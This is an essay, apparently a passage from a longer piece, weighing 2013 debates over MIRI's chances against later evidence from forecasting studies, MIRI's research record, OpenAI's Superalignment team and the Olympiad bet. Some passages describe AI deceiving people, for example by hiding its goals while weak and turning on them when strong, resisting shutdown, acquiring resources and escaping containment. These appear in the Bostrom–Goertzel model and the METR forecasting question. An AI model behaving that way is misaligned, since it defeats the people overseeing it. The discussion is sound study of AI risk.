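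Dai objected that people could supervise very little of the work if the AIs did 50 years of it in a month. In Shulman's example, 50 people checking the work of 100 AIs would have about one hour for every 2,400 hours of AI work. Dai also pointed out that the plan needs time and that less careful rivals might not wait. He thought that if countries cooperated well enough to wait, they would have safer options, such as delaying powerful AI until brain emulation was ready. Shulman agreed that coordination was the biggest challenge, but answered that in past arms races the leader had usually been more than a month ahead. He also said he had never claimed that the plan was risk-free.

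As of 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of their research. So Shulman was right that AI would do a lot of useful research before it was too powerful for people to use. But Dai's main objection still stands, because AI has made its clearest gains in work that people or computers can check, such as code and mathematical proofs. The same systems also help companies build more powerful AI, which Dai also worried about.

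The evidence on wider mobilisation is mixed. Britain has set up the AI Security Institute, and far more people work on AI safety than in 2013. But OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team after ten months. On balance, events since 2013 have made it less likely that MIRI's early mathematics will be indispensable, as Shulman expected, but they haven't shown that the people and AI systems now working on the problem will solve it.

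### Karnofsky and the far future

Karnofsky's disagreement with MIRI also involved the value of the far future. After Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky answered his 2012 critique, he listed three points on which he still differed from them:

- He did not accept that existential catastrophe would be so bad that preventing it should dominate all other charitable aims.
- He was not persuaded that AI was the most important existential risk. Muehlhauser's argument covered how much good it would do to deal with AI well, but not how likely a donor was to be able to help.
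- He thought donors should compare MIRI's general impressiveness with that of every charity asking for money, not just with others working on the same risk.

He guessed that the first and third points came from "relatively deep worldview differences", related to the argument over Pascal's mugging. The first is about the value of success, and the third is about the standard a charity should meet. Only the second point bears directly on MIRI's odds of success, so someone could agree with Karnofsky on the first and third and still give MIRI the same odds as Muehlhauser did.

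The three men discussed their differences again in January 2014, in a recorded *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk*. Karnofsky assumed for the sake of argument that the far future was enormously valuable, but argued that this would not settle what to do. He said that people had become much richer and more powerful since the Industrial Revolution, mostly by doing things that were plainly good without planning where they would lead, and that attempts to foresee the distant future had a very bad record. He therefore wanted to keep this progress going and look into many possible disasters, without relying entirely on one prediction of what was coming.

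Muehlhauser suggested that he and Karnofsky disagreed about how much people can figure out about the future, and Karnofsky called this "our main disagreement". Later Yudkowsky asked whether their different pictures of how AI would play out could explain the whole dispute. Karnofsky thought this was possible, and said he considered human-level AI overwhelmingly likely to turn out well.

Their different pictures of the future led them to different views of economic growth. Karnofsky thought that a richer and more peaceful world would deal better with whatever went wrong. Muehlhauser worried that growth would speed up the building of powerful AI more than research on friendly AI, because many people can work on building powerful AI at once, while friendly AI research has to proceed step by step. Faster growth was therefore good news for Karnofsky and possibly bad news for MIRI, even though they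 might have agreed completely about how fast the economy would grow.

They also argued about values. Karnofsky compared civilisation to a beautiful painting with dirt on it. He wanted the dirt removed but wasn't sure that a painting a billion times larger would be a billion times better. Yudkowsky thought it was common sense that most of the value that will ever exist is among other stars, since there are so many of them.

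To test how much this mattered, Yudkowsky asked what Karnofsky would do differently if he accepted the goal of maximising the chance of an acceptable long-run outcome. Karnofsky first said that not much would change, then that he would be somewhat more confident about concentrating on AI and the far future, though not hugely so. Yudkowsky also considered the reverse case and said that if he ran GiveWell, he would not devote it entirely to existential risk. A change of values or beliefs would therefore have changed what each man did less than their arguments suggest, partly because their organisations had different jobs.

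The conversation was mostly about which causes deserve money, so it is weaker evidence about MIRI's odds than Shulman's remark. Karnofsky also said that MIRI had not impressed him as an organisation in the past, and that he had only partly changed his mind. His view of the future therefore doesn't explain all his doubts about MIRI.

### A model of one disagreement

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, turned a dispute about AI's long-run course into a chain of probabilities. The dispute was between Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher. In their model, a catastrophe happens only if all of the following are true:

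- An AI far more capable than people is possible.
- Somebody builds an AI that improves itself until it becomes one.
- Nobody contains it before it can take over the world.
- Its makers fail to give it safe goals.
- It doesn't develop safe goals by itself.
- No other agent, such as another AI, deters it.

The chance of catastrophe is the product of the six probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps. Bostrom and Goertzel differed over three of them. Bostrom thought an AI might hide its real goals while it was weak and turn on people once it was strong enough to win. Goertzel expected a less capable AI to reveal its bad goals before it learned to hide them, which would give people time to shut it down. Bostrom also thought it much harder to give an AI human values than Goertzel did. He expected an AI to protect whatever goals it already had, while Goertzel thought very capable minds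 might converge on similar values, which people might not like.

Baum and colleagues set the other three probabilities to 1 and chose figures to represent the two men's views on the rest. They found that the choice of expert could greatly change the estimated risk, but they intended their figures as illustrations. The model is more useful for showing which probabilities experts disagree about than for measuring how much they disagree.

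It also shows how the long-run model affects an organisation's odds. MIRI's research would mainly reduce the chance that an AI's makers fail to give it safe goals. Suppose two people agree that MIRI reduces this chance by one percentage point. One sees a 90% chance that nobody contains the AI and a 90% chance that it doesn't develop safe goals by itself, so they estimate that MIRI reduces the risk of catastrophe by 0.81 points (0.9 × 0.9 × 1). The other puts both chances at 30% and gets a reduction of only 0.09 points. Their estimates differ by a factor of nine, although they have the same opinion of MIRI's research.

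### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the most thorough test of why informed people disagree about AI risk. It began with a tournament between June and October 2022, in which specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records, estimated risks to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Both groups had reasons to share persuasive arguments, but neither changed the other's estimates much.

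The two groups were often closer about the near future. The experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, so the experts' forecast was five years too late and the superforecasters' was ten. That is some reason to trust the experts more on how fast AI improves, but it is little evidence about whether very capable AI will be dangerous.

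Some readers thought that the groups had failed to agree because they had not spent enough time on each other's arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in a second study in April and May 2023, which they describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned participants.

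The participants read background material, argued on a private forum and held video calls in pairs, one from each side. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the economy tiny, for at least a million years.

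| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously, not because of the sceptics' arguments. By the end, both groups could summarise the other side's case well. A lack of time or understanding therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the gap, though some participants still felt the other side had misunderstood them.

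### How much near-term events would help

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising ones. The best question was whether METR, or a group like it, would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

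The researchers illustrated this with a sceptic whom they called Blake and a concerned participant whom they called Yael.

| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

A positive finding would widen their gap from about 23 points to 30, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. A negative finding would narrow it to about 19. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance of a positive finding, so the gap should shrink by about one point on average, or roughly 5%.

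Even this small figure depends on whose forecast of METR's finding one uses. Yael can't expect her estimate to fall on average. She gives a positive finding a probability of 0.315, so the average of her possible later estimates is 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 = 22.9, which is her current estimate. The expected gap shrinks only because the combined forecast gives a positive finding a lower probability than she does.

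The sceptics started out so confident that no likely event could move them far. Someone who gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe can't consistently think they are more than 10% likely to raise it to 1% later. The participants also forecast each event separately, and several surprises together might narrow the gap much more than any one of them would.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups disagreed less when they considered a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes, including extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale.

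| When a bad outcome happens | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

The researchers calculated the last row from the chance that none of these outcomes would happen, and medians don't have to add up. Much of the dispute appears to be about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics thought some important jobs would still need people, robots would lag behind, and society might choose not to use the most powerful systems.

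Timing explains less than half of this convergence. The concerned group's final estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 167 times the sceptics' estimate. For the wider set of bad outcomes by the same date, the ratio was 4.6, and extending the period to a thousand years reduced it to 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the narrowing came from the broader definition and one quarter from the longer period. Extending the period first might give different shares, but the study doesn't report the figures needed to calculate them.

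The groups also disagreed about how AI would behave. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.02% for the median sceptic. Sceptics thought that few of the goals an AI might have would require killing everyone, and that doing so would be very hard. The concerned group thought that an AI with almost any goal might want the resources people depend on, or see people as a threat.

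Some of these differences went beyond AI. Sceptics thought that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, and that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought that survival would require many things to go right, and that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others. They also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour first. The most informative near-term question for the sceptics was whether other superforecasters would become more worried. A large fall in worry among leading alignment researchers would have reassured the concerned group but made no difference to the median sceptic.

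Rosenberg and colleagues warn that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well over such long periods. The answers were also unstable. Asked how likely a catastrophe would be if AI caused two increasingly deadly disasters by 2030, the concerned participants gave a median estimate of 37% after about ten minutes on the question, but 17% after about an hour. The researchers had also chosen participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how far experts in general differ.

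### From the risk to an organisation's odds

The study covers the risk from AI, which is only part of the question about MIRI. A person's risk estimate roughly reflects how likely they think it is that powerful AI arrives and that people would otherwise lack a solution they need. If both groups gave MIRI a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, their median risk estimates of 20% and 0.12% would imply odds of about 0.2% and 0.0012%. The whole gap between these odds would then come from the long-run model.

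But nobody asked the participants for that 1%. A concerned participant might think MIRI's research hopeless, and a sceptic might think it excellent but unnecessary. The participants' risk estimates also allow for the safety work they expect people to do. Some sceptics gave low figures partly because they expected researchers to solve the problem, so those figures may reflect a high opinion of the research.

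One of the study's questions came closer to being about a research programme. Participants estimated the probability that, by 2030, there would be a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work. The median answer was 5% in both groups. The median concerned participant would put the risk of catastrophe at 2% if such a solution appeared and at almost 24% if it didn't. The median sceptic would put it at 0.1% either way.

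The groups gave the same odds of technical success but disagreed completely about what it would change. This is the study's best evidence that views of the long-run future can divide people who agree about the research itself. It is still weak evidence about MIRI, because the question covered everyone's research and participants spent only about ten minutes on it.

### Other studies of why experts differ

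Participants in a small study may have unusual reasons for disagreeing. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked for reasons for disagreement in a much larger set of public arguments, taken from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They used several language models to extract each speaker's conclusions and supporting premises, and to find premises that contradicted each other. Two people checked the arguments extracted for 30 speakers.

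On existential risk, the models found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The speakers rarely disagreed about present facts and differed mainly about what would happen and what would cause it. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both considered human extinction unacceptable and agreed about what AI could currently do, but they disagreed about how fast it would improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Disagreements about friendships between people and AI depended more on values and definitions.

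This fits the 2023 study, and suggests that different values are not the main reason people disagree about the risk. Values could still matter a lot to donors, because the guests were discussing whether AI was dangerous, not how much a tiny reduction in the danger was worth. The models also had to infer the more than 40% of value judgements that speakers left unstated, and podcast guests may not give the real reasons for their opinions.

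Unfamiliarity with AI safety is another possible explanation, at least among AI researchers in general. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who worked on AI or had studied it at graduate level. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some thought of future AI as a tool that people could always turn off, while others expected it to develop its own drives and resist control. The people who were least concerned about catastrophe also knew the least about AI safety. About 63% of respondents knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek things like resources and self-preservation.

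Field thinks explaining such concepts better might help. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so the link doesn't show that reading would make the others worry. Only about one in ten of the people he contacted answered, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship he had taken part in. The sceptics in the 2023 study also learned the arguments and remained sceptical. Ignorance is even less likely to explain the gap between Shulman and Yudkowsky, who had both worked at MIRI and knew these ideas well.

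## Finding predictions that could settle the question early

Shulman and Yudkowsky could also have made different predictions about MIRI's next few years and waited to see who was right. In 2013 they tried to agree on some predictions to test but failed, partly because people who disagree about the distant future often expect similar things in the near future.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had this problem in 2021, when they argued about how suddenly AI would become powerful. Yudkowsky expected business as usual until the world began to end, while Christiano expected smooth growth that would eventually transform everything. Yudkowsky thought they would make the same predictions for the next few years, because both knew that good forecasters extend existing trends. Christiano suspected that their near-term predictions did differ, but said that if they didn't, Yudkowsky could not point to the world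 five years later as evidence that he had been right.

The ratio of the probabilities that two forecasters gave a result measures how strongly it supports one forecaster over the other. If both gave a 90% chance that MIRI's workshops would produce several papers a year, the ratio is 1, and the papers, however good, support neither forecaster over the other.

People can also agree about a fact and draw opposite conclusions from it. In the October 2013 conversation published by Open Philanthropy, one participant said that the easiest route to powerful AI was probably a massive "kluge" of machine learning and narrower programs, unlike anything a designer concerned with safety would build from the ground up. This was a good prediction, and MIRI saw it as a reason to start on the theory of a safer design. Dewey later expected AI to come from machine learning too, but he thought this made it doubtful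 that MIRI's theory would apply.

### The tests proposed in 2013

In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, Yudkowsky asked Shulman to name the first thing he thought Yudkowsky couldn't achieve, but that would make him give up his way of estimating if Yudkowsky did achieve it. Shulman suggested several tests.

The most demanding prediction was that a small MIRI team would make two advances in AI as important as Judea Pearl's causal networks, as judged by people like Peter Norvig. Pearl's networks let a program reason about causes and effects under uncertainty, and changed the whole field. Shulman said that two such advances would make him "stop complaining" and would strongly suggest that MIRI could be more productive than the rest of AI research. But the advances would solve only some of the problems in building a safe AI, and they wouldn't show that MIRI was needed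 to solve them.

Yudkowsky replied that MIRI should not publish results that big, because much less would be enough to attract funding. He said that if there were some reason to take the risk, MIRI might show them to someone like Norvig on a trusted oversight committee. He also expected advances in friendliness to excite people less than advances that helped them build AI, even when the mathematics was just as hard. His caution makes sense if publication could speed up dangerous AI. But it means that outsiders would never see the best evidence for MIRI, so they couldn't tell whether it had made any secret breakthroughs.

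Yudkowsky also asked why it had to be two advances. He argued, rightly, that if Shulman thought even one was very unlikely, Shulman should change his mind a good deal when it happened. Shulman accepted that a surprising success should raise his estimate of Yudkowsky's abilities, but saw no reason to give up statistics because of it. Wei Dai said he would give up ordinary reasoning about track records only if Yudkowsky did so well that Dai suspected him of being "an alien avatar".

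Shulman next suggested a jury of AI researchers, who would rate the workshops' output without knowing, as far as possible, whose work it was. If they found MIRI's workshops many times more productive than researchers with similar or better credentials, Shulman would say his model was badly wrong. Yudkowsky called academics' opinions a terrible test for any idea that lacks overwhelming evidence. He thought the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology would all fail it. Shulman answered that a National Academy of Sciences panel had judged such nanotechnology possible, and that nobody had yet asked experts for a more detailed verdict.

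The jury would also have been hard to recruit. Muehlhauser wanted people such as Norvig, Scott Aaronson, Stuart Russell and Michael Nielsen, but only if they would spend hundreds of hours on the arguments first. He didn't know how to get 400 hours from Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher. In November 2012 Ng had seemed to think human-level AI was a century or more away, but by May 2013 he was speaking publicly of decades. So a jury's view of how relevant MIRI's work was could have changed within months.

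Open Philanthropy's 2016 reviewers came closest to being this jury, and most of them were unimpressed. But Yudkowsky had said that he didn't particularly expect MIRI to meet such a standard before the end of the world. If he had given MIRI a 5% chance of winning over the jury and Shulman had given it 2%, they would have put the chance of failure at 95% and 98%, so MIRI's failure would favour Shulman only slightly.

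Shulman also offered to let Yudkowsky list what he or MIRI planned to attempt over the next one, three and five years. Shulman would then pick an item and make it precise. This would have avoided a lot of preparation and an argument about what ordinary results lead to in the far future. Yudkowsky didn't supply a list. He complained that Shulman kept saying what would convince him about friendly AI, when the question was what would *first* show that Shulman's approach made bad predictions. Shulman replied that he couldn't say what came next without knowing what Yudkowsky would try.

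The remaining test was a forecasting contest. Shulman said he would give more weight to Yudkowsky's judgement if Yudkowsky did well on DAGGRE, a prediction market that covered world politics and was adding questions on technology. Yudkowsky was willing to take part if it took little effort and enough people agreed that it mattered, but he wanted some of them to commit in writing to large donations if he succeeded. He expected the next group of pessimists to dismiss the result anyway. He did not necessarily expect to beat the better groups on geopolitics, and Shulman admitted that most of DAGGRE's questions were too short-term to be very informative about basic science.

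Yudkowsky mentioned that he had already scored eight out of eight on a quiz from 80,000 Hours, and he recalled getting nine out of ten right when asked for answers he was 90% sure of. Someone whose "90% sure" answers are right 90% of the time has a 39% chance of getting exactly nine out of ten. For someone whose answers are right 80% of the time, the chance is 27%. The second result is therefore only weak evidence of good calibration, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 to 1.

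Shulman then made a prediction of his own about people with similarly high test scores, a good knowledge of machine learning and successful careers. He expected that those who did best on such quizzes would give estimates of MIRI's chances much closer to his than to Yudkowsky's. Nobody seems to have tried this, though it would have been the easiest of the tests to run.

### Yudkowsky's demand

Yudkowsky asked what "least impossible thing" he could do that Shulman's model ruled out. This was fair, because anyone who calls an estimate too high should be able to say what would change their mind. But a model that gives probabilities has no single point at which outcomes become impossible.

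Shulman said roughly which results would surprise him. He would not be surprised if workshop participants made progress in line with their known abilities, or somewhat faster, since a workshop collects ideas that people have developed over a longer period. He would be quite surprised if Yudkowsky reliably made personal contributions at the level of the best mathematicians and AI researchers, and surprised if work on MIRI's strange problems regularly led to huge gains on the problems that people like Pearl and Ng worked on.

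Proof of great talent would not have convinced Shulman. If John von Neumann, one of the best mathematicians of the 20th century, had made similar claims about friendly AI and couldn't bring his peers to within a factor of ten of his estimate, Shulman wouldn't have believed him either. This fits Shulman's statement that he and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about the world outside MIRI. Tests of MIRI's productivity could therefore have settled only a small part of the dispute.

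Yudkowsky never named a result that would lower his confidence. If he had, MIRI's donors could have checked for it five years later.

### How strong the evidence has to be

Suppose a sceptic gives MIRI a 0.5% chance of making the difference between catastrophe and survival. What would it take to raise this to 10%? By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if MIRI will make the difference, divided by its probability if MIRI won't. A 0.5% chance is odds of 0.005 ÷ 0.995, or about 0.00503. A 10% chance is odds of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.111. The likelihood ratio therefore has to be 0.111 ÷ 0.00503, or about 22.

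Ordinary achievements are much weaker evidence than this. Suppose MIRI has an 80% chance of meeting its goals for the year if it is on the way to making the difference, and a 60% chance if it isn't. Meeting them would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.33, and it would take 11 such years to reach a combined ratio of 22, even if the years were independent.

A single advance as big as Pearl's could provide almost all the evidence needed to settle the question. Suppose the chance of one within five years is 60% if MIRI will make the difference and 3% if it won't. The likelihood ratio is then 20 if the advance appears, and 0.40 ÷ 0.97, about 0.41, if it doesn't. Here is how each outcome would change the estimates of the sceptic and of an optimist who starts at 10%.

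| | Sceptic | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5% | 10% |
| After an advance as big as Pearl's | 9.1% | 69% |
| After five years without one | 0.2% | 4.4% |

The optimist and the sceptic agree about how to read the evidence, so it multiplies their odds by the same number, and those odds stay 22 times apart whatever happens. A donor learns a lot about MIRI from the advance but less about which of the two was the better forecaster. The optimist would have given the advance an 8.7% chance and the sceptic 3.3%, so seeing it favours the optimist by about 2.6 to 1. Five years without an advance favours the sceptic by only 1.06 to 1.

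Waiting for a breakthrough is a poor way to settle this kind of disagreement, because the most likely result is no breakthrough, which both people expected. A better test is a question on which they give very different probabilities, even if the answer matters less.

### What MIRI did next

People soon argued about what MIRI's record was. Slate Star Codex's *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014) quotes a critic whose main complaint about effective altruism was that the effective altruists he knew donated to MIRI despite its output over the previous decade.

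In September 2016, Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues published MIRI's best-known technical result, on logical induction. It describes a program that assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements and treats them like market prices. The program sets them so that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Many other good properties follow from this condition. The program is far too slow to use in practice. Still, Soares had hoped for serious progress on five open problems within five years, and the result solved much of one of them.

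In 2021 Garrabrant proposed "finite factored sets", a new way to work out from data which things come before others. He presented it as an alternative to Pearl's approach, so it is natural to compare it with Shulman's test. It has had far less influence than Pearl's networks. MIRI's researchers also helped develop ideas that others now use, such as corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction) and deceptive alignment (an AI behaving well during training only because this serves some other goal).

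By Shulman's standards, this is roughly what a talented small group would produce. At least one result impressed a leading outsider, but nothing in it suggests that MIRI could outdo the rest of the field.

Outsiders know less about the next few years. In late 2018 MIRI announced that it had begun new lines of research and would keep most of the results private by default, in keeping with what Yudkowsky had told Shulman. At the end of 2020 Soares wrote that this work had largely failed, meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. His statement is strong evidence of failure, because MIRI had good reason to report success if it could.

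MIRI (2025) says technical research stopped being its main focus around 2022. According to a footnote that a commenter quoted in a discussion of *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, its leaders, Soares and Yudkowsky, think humanity, at its present level of ability, should not be attempting the technical problem. They would rather enhance human intelligence first and leave the problem to smarter people.

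Wei Dai had recommended something similar in 2013, when Yudkowsky asked him for a concrete alternative to MIRI's plan. Dai's suggestions included human intelligence enhancement, research on strategy, and public advocacy about the dangers of AI progress. This suggests that Dai's estimate of the research plan was better than Yudkowsky's. It doesn't prove that MIRI should have followed his advice then, since a campaign in 2013 might have found no audience.

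Some of MIRI's former researchers have tried to continue the theoretical work elsewhere. One commenter discussing MIRI's June 2024 newsletter (MIRI, 2024) wrote that a network set up for this purpose had received only small amounts of funding, and that the field still had no institutional home.

### MIRI in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. It argues for the worldwide halt that MIRI (2024) had made its objective. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, more than four times its 2013 income. It had about seven people working on communications and a second team on policy, and did only a little technical alignment research. It had also published a draft international agreement on a halt.

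Members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, though MIRI said it did not yet know how much of this would lead to action. Donors were less enthusiastic than MIRI had hoped. Its first fundraiser in six years had a goal of $6 million and brought in $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds.

By autumn 2026, AI chief executives and more than 1,000 employees had called for a possible slowdown in the industry. MIRI may have contributed to this, but so did a series of incidents with rogue AI systems and a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic. Nobody can say how much of the change would have happened without MIRI.

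In Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), Soares compares AI companies' safety teams to alchemists who install extractor fans in the laboratory. The fans help, but they don't make the potion of immortality work. He wants the United States and China to monitor advanced AI chips as they would nuclear material. In October 2026 he put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 50%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026).

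Soares's forecast has a date, but people can score it only if humanity survives past it. Suppose he means a 55% chance of extinction by then, and a critic gives 5%. If humanity is still here in October 2036, that outcome will favour the critic by 0.95 to 0.45, or about two to one. Soares could also say that the world survived because governments listened to him. Judging that claim would require both of them to state now how likely they think extinction is with and without a halt.

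MIRI's current work is no easier to test than its research was. In a discussion of its fundraiser, a staff member wrote that MIRI wants the freedom to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of working, without fully justifying each one (MIRI, 2025). This is a reasonable way to run a campaign, but it gives a sceptical donor few results to check.

### Which 2013 estimates look better now

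The answer depends on what a person meant by success.

| Meaning of success | Estimates from 2013 | Record by late 2026 | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI builds a friendly AI | Yudkowsky's stated aim, without a figure | MIRI had dropped the aim by 2015 | Estimates near zero |
| Someone else builds one with MIRI's work | Yosarian2's 5% for a big direct impact is the closest | Others use its concepts but hardly any of its mathematics | Low estimates for the mathematics; undecided for the concepts |
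| MIRI makes the difference between catastrophe and survival | Shulman: less than 10% | MIRI has given up on its research as the route | Shulman, as far as the research goes |
| MIRI solves its technical problems | No figures | Partial results, then a change of direction | Low estimates |
| Humanity comes through | Rain: about 10%; Shulman: more than 50% | Still undecided | Neither |

If "valuable" has Kawoomba's looser meaning, which included speeding up other people's work, the optimists of 2013 did well. MIRI says its work helped found the field of AI alignment, and people who disagree with it about almost everything else could accept this. For example, MIRI helped bring Open Philanthropy into the field, and Open Philanthropy went on to fund much of it.

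The record supports Shulman's low estimate of MIRI's research more than it supports his reasons. He expected other people to solve the problem once AI came closer, while MIRI's leaders gave up because they thought nobody would solve it in time. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) reports that the institute's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds AI smarter than people this decade. Both views imply that MIRI's mathematics won't save the world, so a donor can't tell which is right from its failure to do so.

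MIRI could still make the difference by persuading governments. People who gave it very low odds in 2013 because of its mathematics may not have considered this route, which is a good reason not to treat the lowest estimates as confirmed.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment team had a stated goal and a four-year deadline, as Shulman had asked of MIRI. The four years began in July 2023, and OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. They planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person and then run it on a very large scale, which is close to what Shulman had described ten years earlier.

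The team published one of its main results that December. To study whether people could supervise an AI more capable than themselves, it used a weak AI in place of the people. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers, including mistakes, from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor but below its own full ability. The result was encouraging but far from a solution.

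In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. He went on to lead similar work at Anthropic.

The dissolution is only weak evidence that the Metaculus forecasters, whose combined forecast gave the team a 1% chance of success, were right about the research. An optimist who gave the team a 20% chance would still have expected it to fail with probability 0.80, not far below the forecasters' 0.99.

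The risk of an early closure can still lower an estimate a lot. Suppose someone gave the team a 20% chance of success, assuming it would have four years and the computers OpenAI had promised. If there was only a 50% chance of it getting both, the right estimate was about 10%.

### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found a near-term question on which they disagreed, which was how likely an AI was to perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more and Christiano at 8%. Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps in AI's abilities were more likely than Christiano did, and a gold medal so soon would have been a large jump by the standards of 2021.

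In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached the gold-medal standard, solving five of the six problems and scoring 35 points out of 42. The result favours Yudkowsky by at least two to one. If both systems had failed, the result would have favoured Christiano by only 0.92 to 0.84. Someone who had thought the two men equally likely to have the better model of AI progress should now give Yudkowsky's about a 67% chance of being better.

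Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these contests. Neither of the two systems solved the sixth problem in 2025, so he did a little better on that prediction.

A likelihood ratio of two to one is modest evidence, and both men had thought a gold medal unlikely. It would take between four and five independent results of this strength to reach the likelihood ratio of 22. The bet was about how fast AI would improve, so its result is only weak evidence about whether AI will kill everyone, and weaker evidence about whether MIRI could have prevented that. Someone can believe that AI is improving even faster than Yudkowsky expected and still think that ordinary engineering will keep it safe.

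The bet was nevertheless a better test than any that Shulman and Yudkowsky discussed in 2013. It had a date and a clear result, and the two men wrote down different numbers in advance.

### Near-term accuracy and long-run forecasts

If the best short-term forecasters tended to agree about the long run, a donor could follow them. Shulman's prediction about quiz scores relied on a similar assumption.

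The Forecasting Research Institute has compared forecasters' accuracy with their views on AI risk. By 2025 a few dozen questions from its 2022 tournament had been resolved, and it scored the participants' answers. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. People's accuracy on these questions showed no clear relationship with how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was, and the best near-term forecasters included both worried people and sceptics.

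The two groups did differ on AI. On average, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, and AI specialists gave 8.6%. This one result favours the specialists' view of how fast AI improves by almost four to one. But the questions covered only three years, and several of the AI questions measured nearly the same thing, so one surprise could decide many of them at once.

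A weak relationship between near-term accuracy and long-run judgement could easily be missed with so few questions, so it is too early to say the two are unrelated. But there is no evidence yet that the best forecasters would agree with either Shulman or Yudkowsky about MIRI.

Even a clear answer about the speed of AI would have a mixed effect on MIRI's odds. In 2013 Shulman said he would be surprised if people could build human-level AI within 20 years, and progress since then makes that forecast look too slow. If powerful AI comes sooner, early work like MIRI's is more likely to be relevant, but there is less time to finish it. Observer B, who gave MIRI a 0.018% chance, might double the figure for timing, halve the figure for a solution, and end up with the same estimate.
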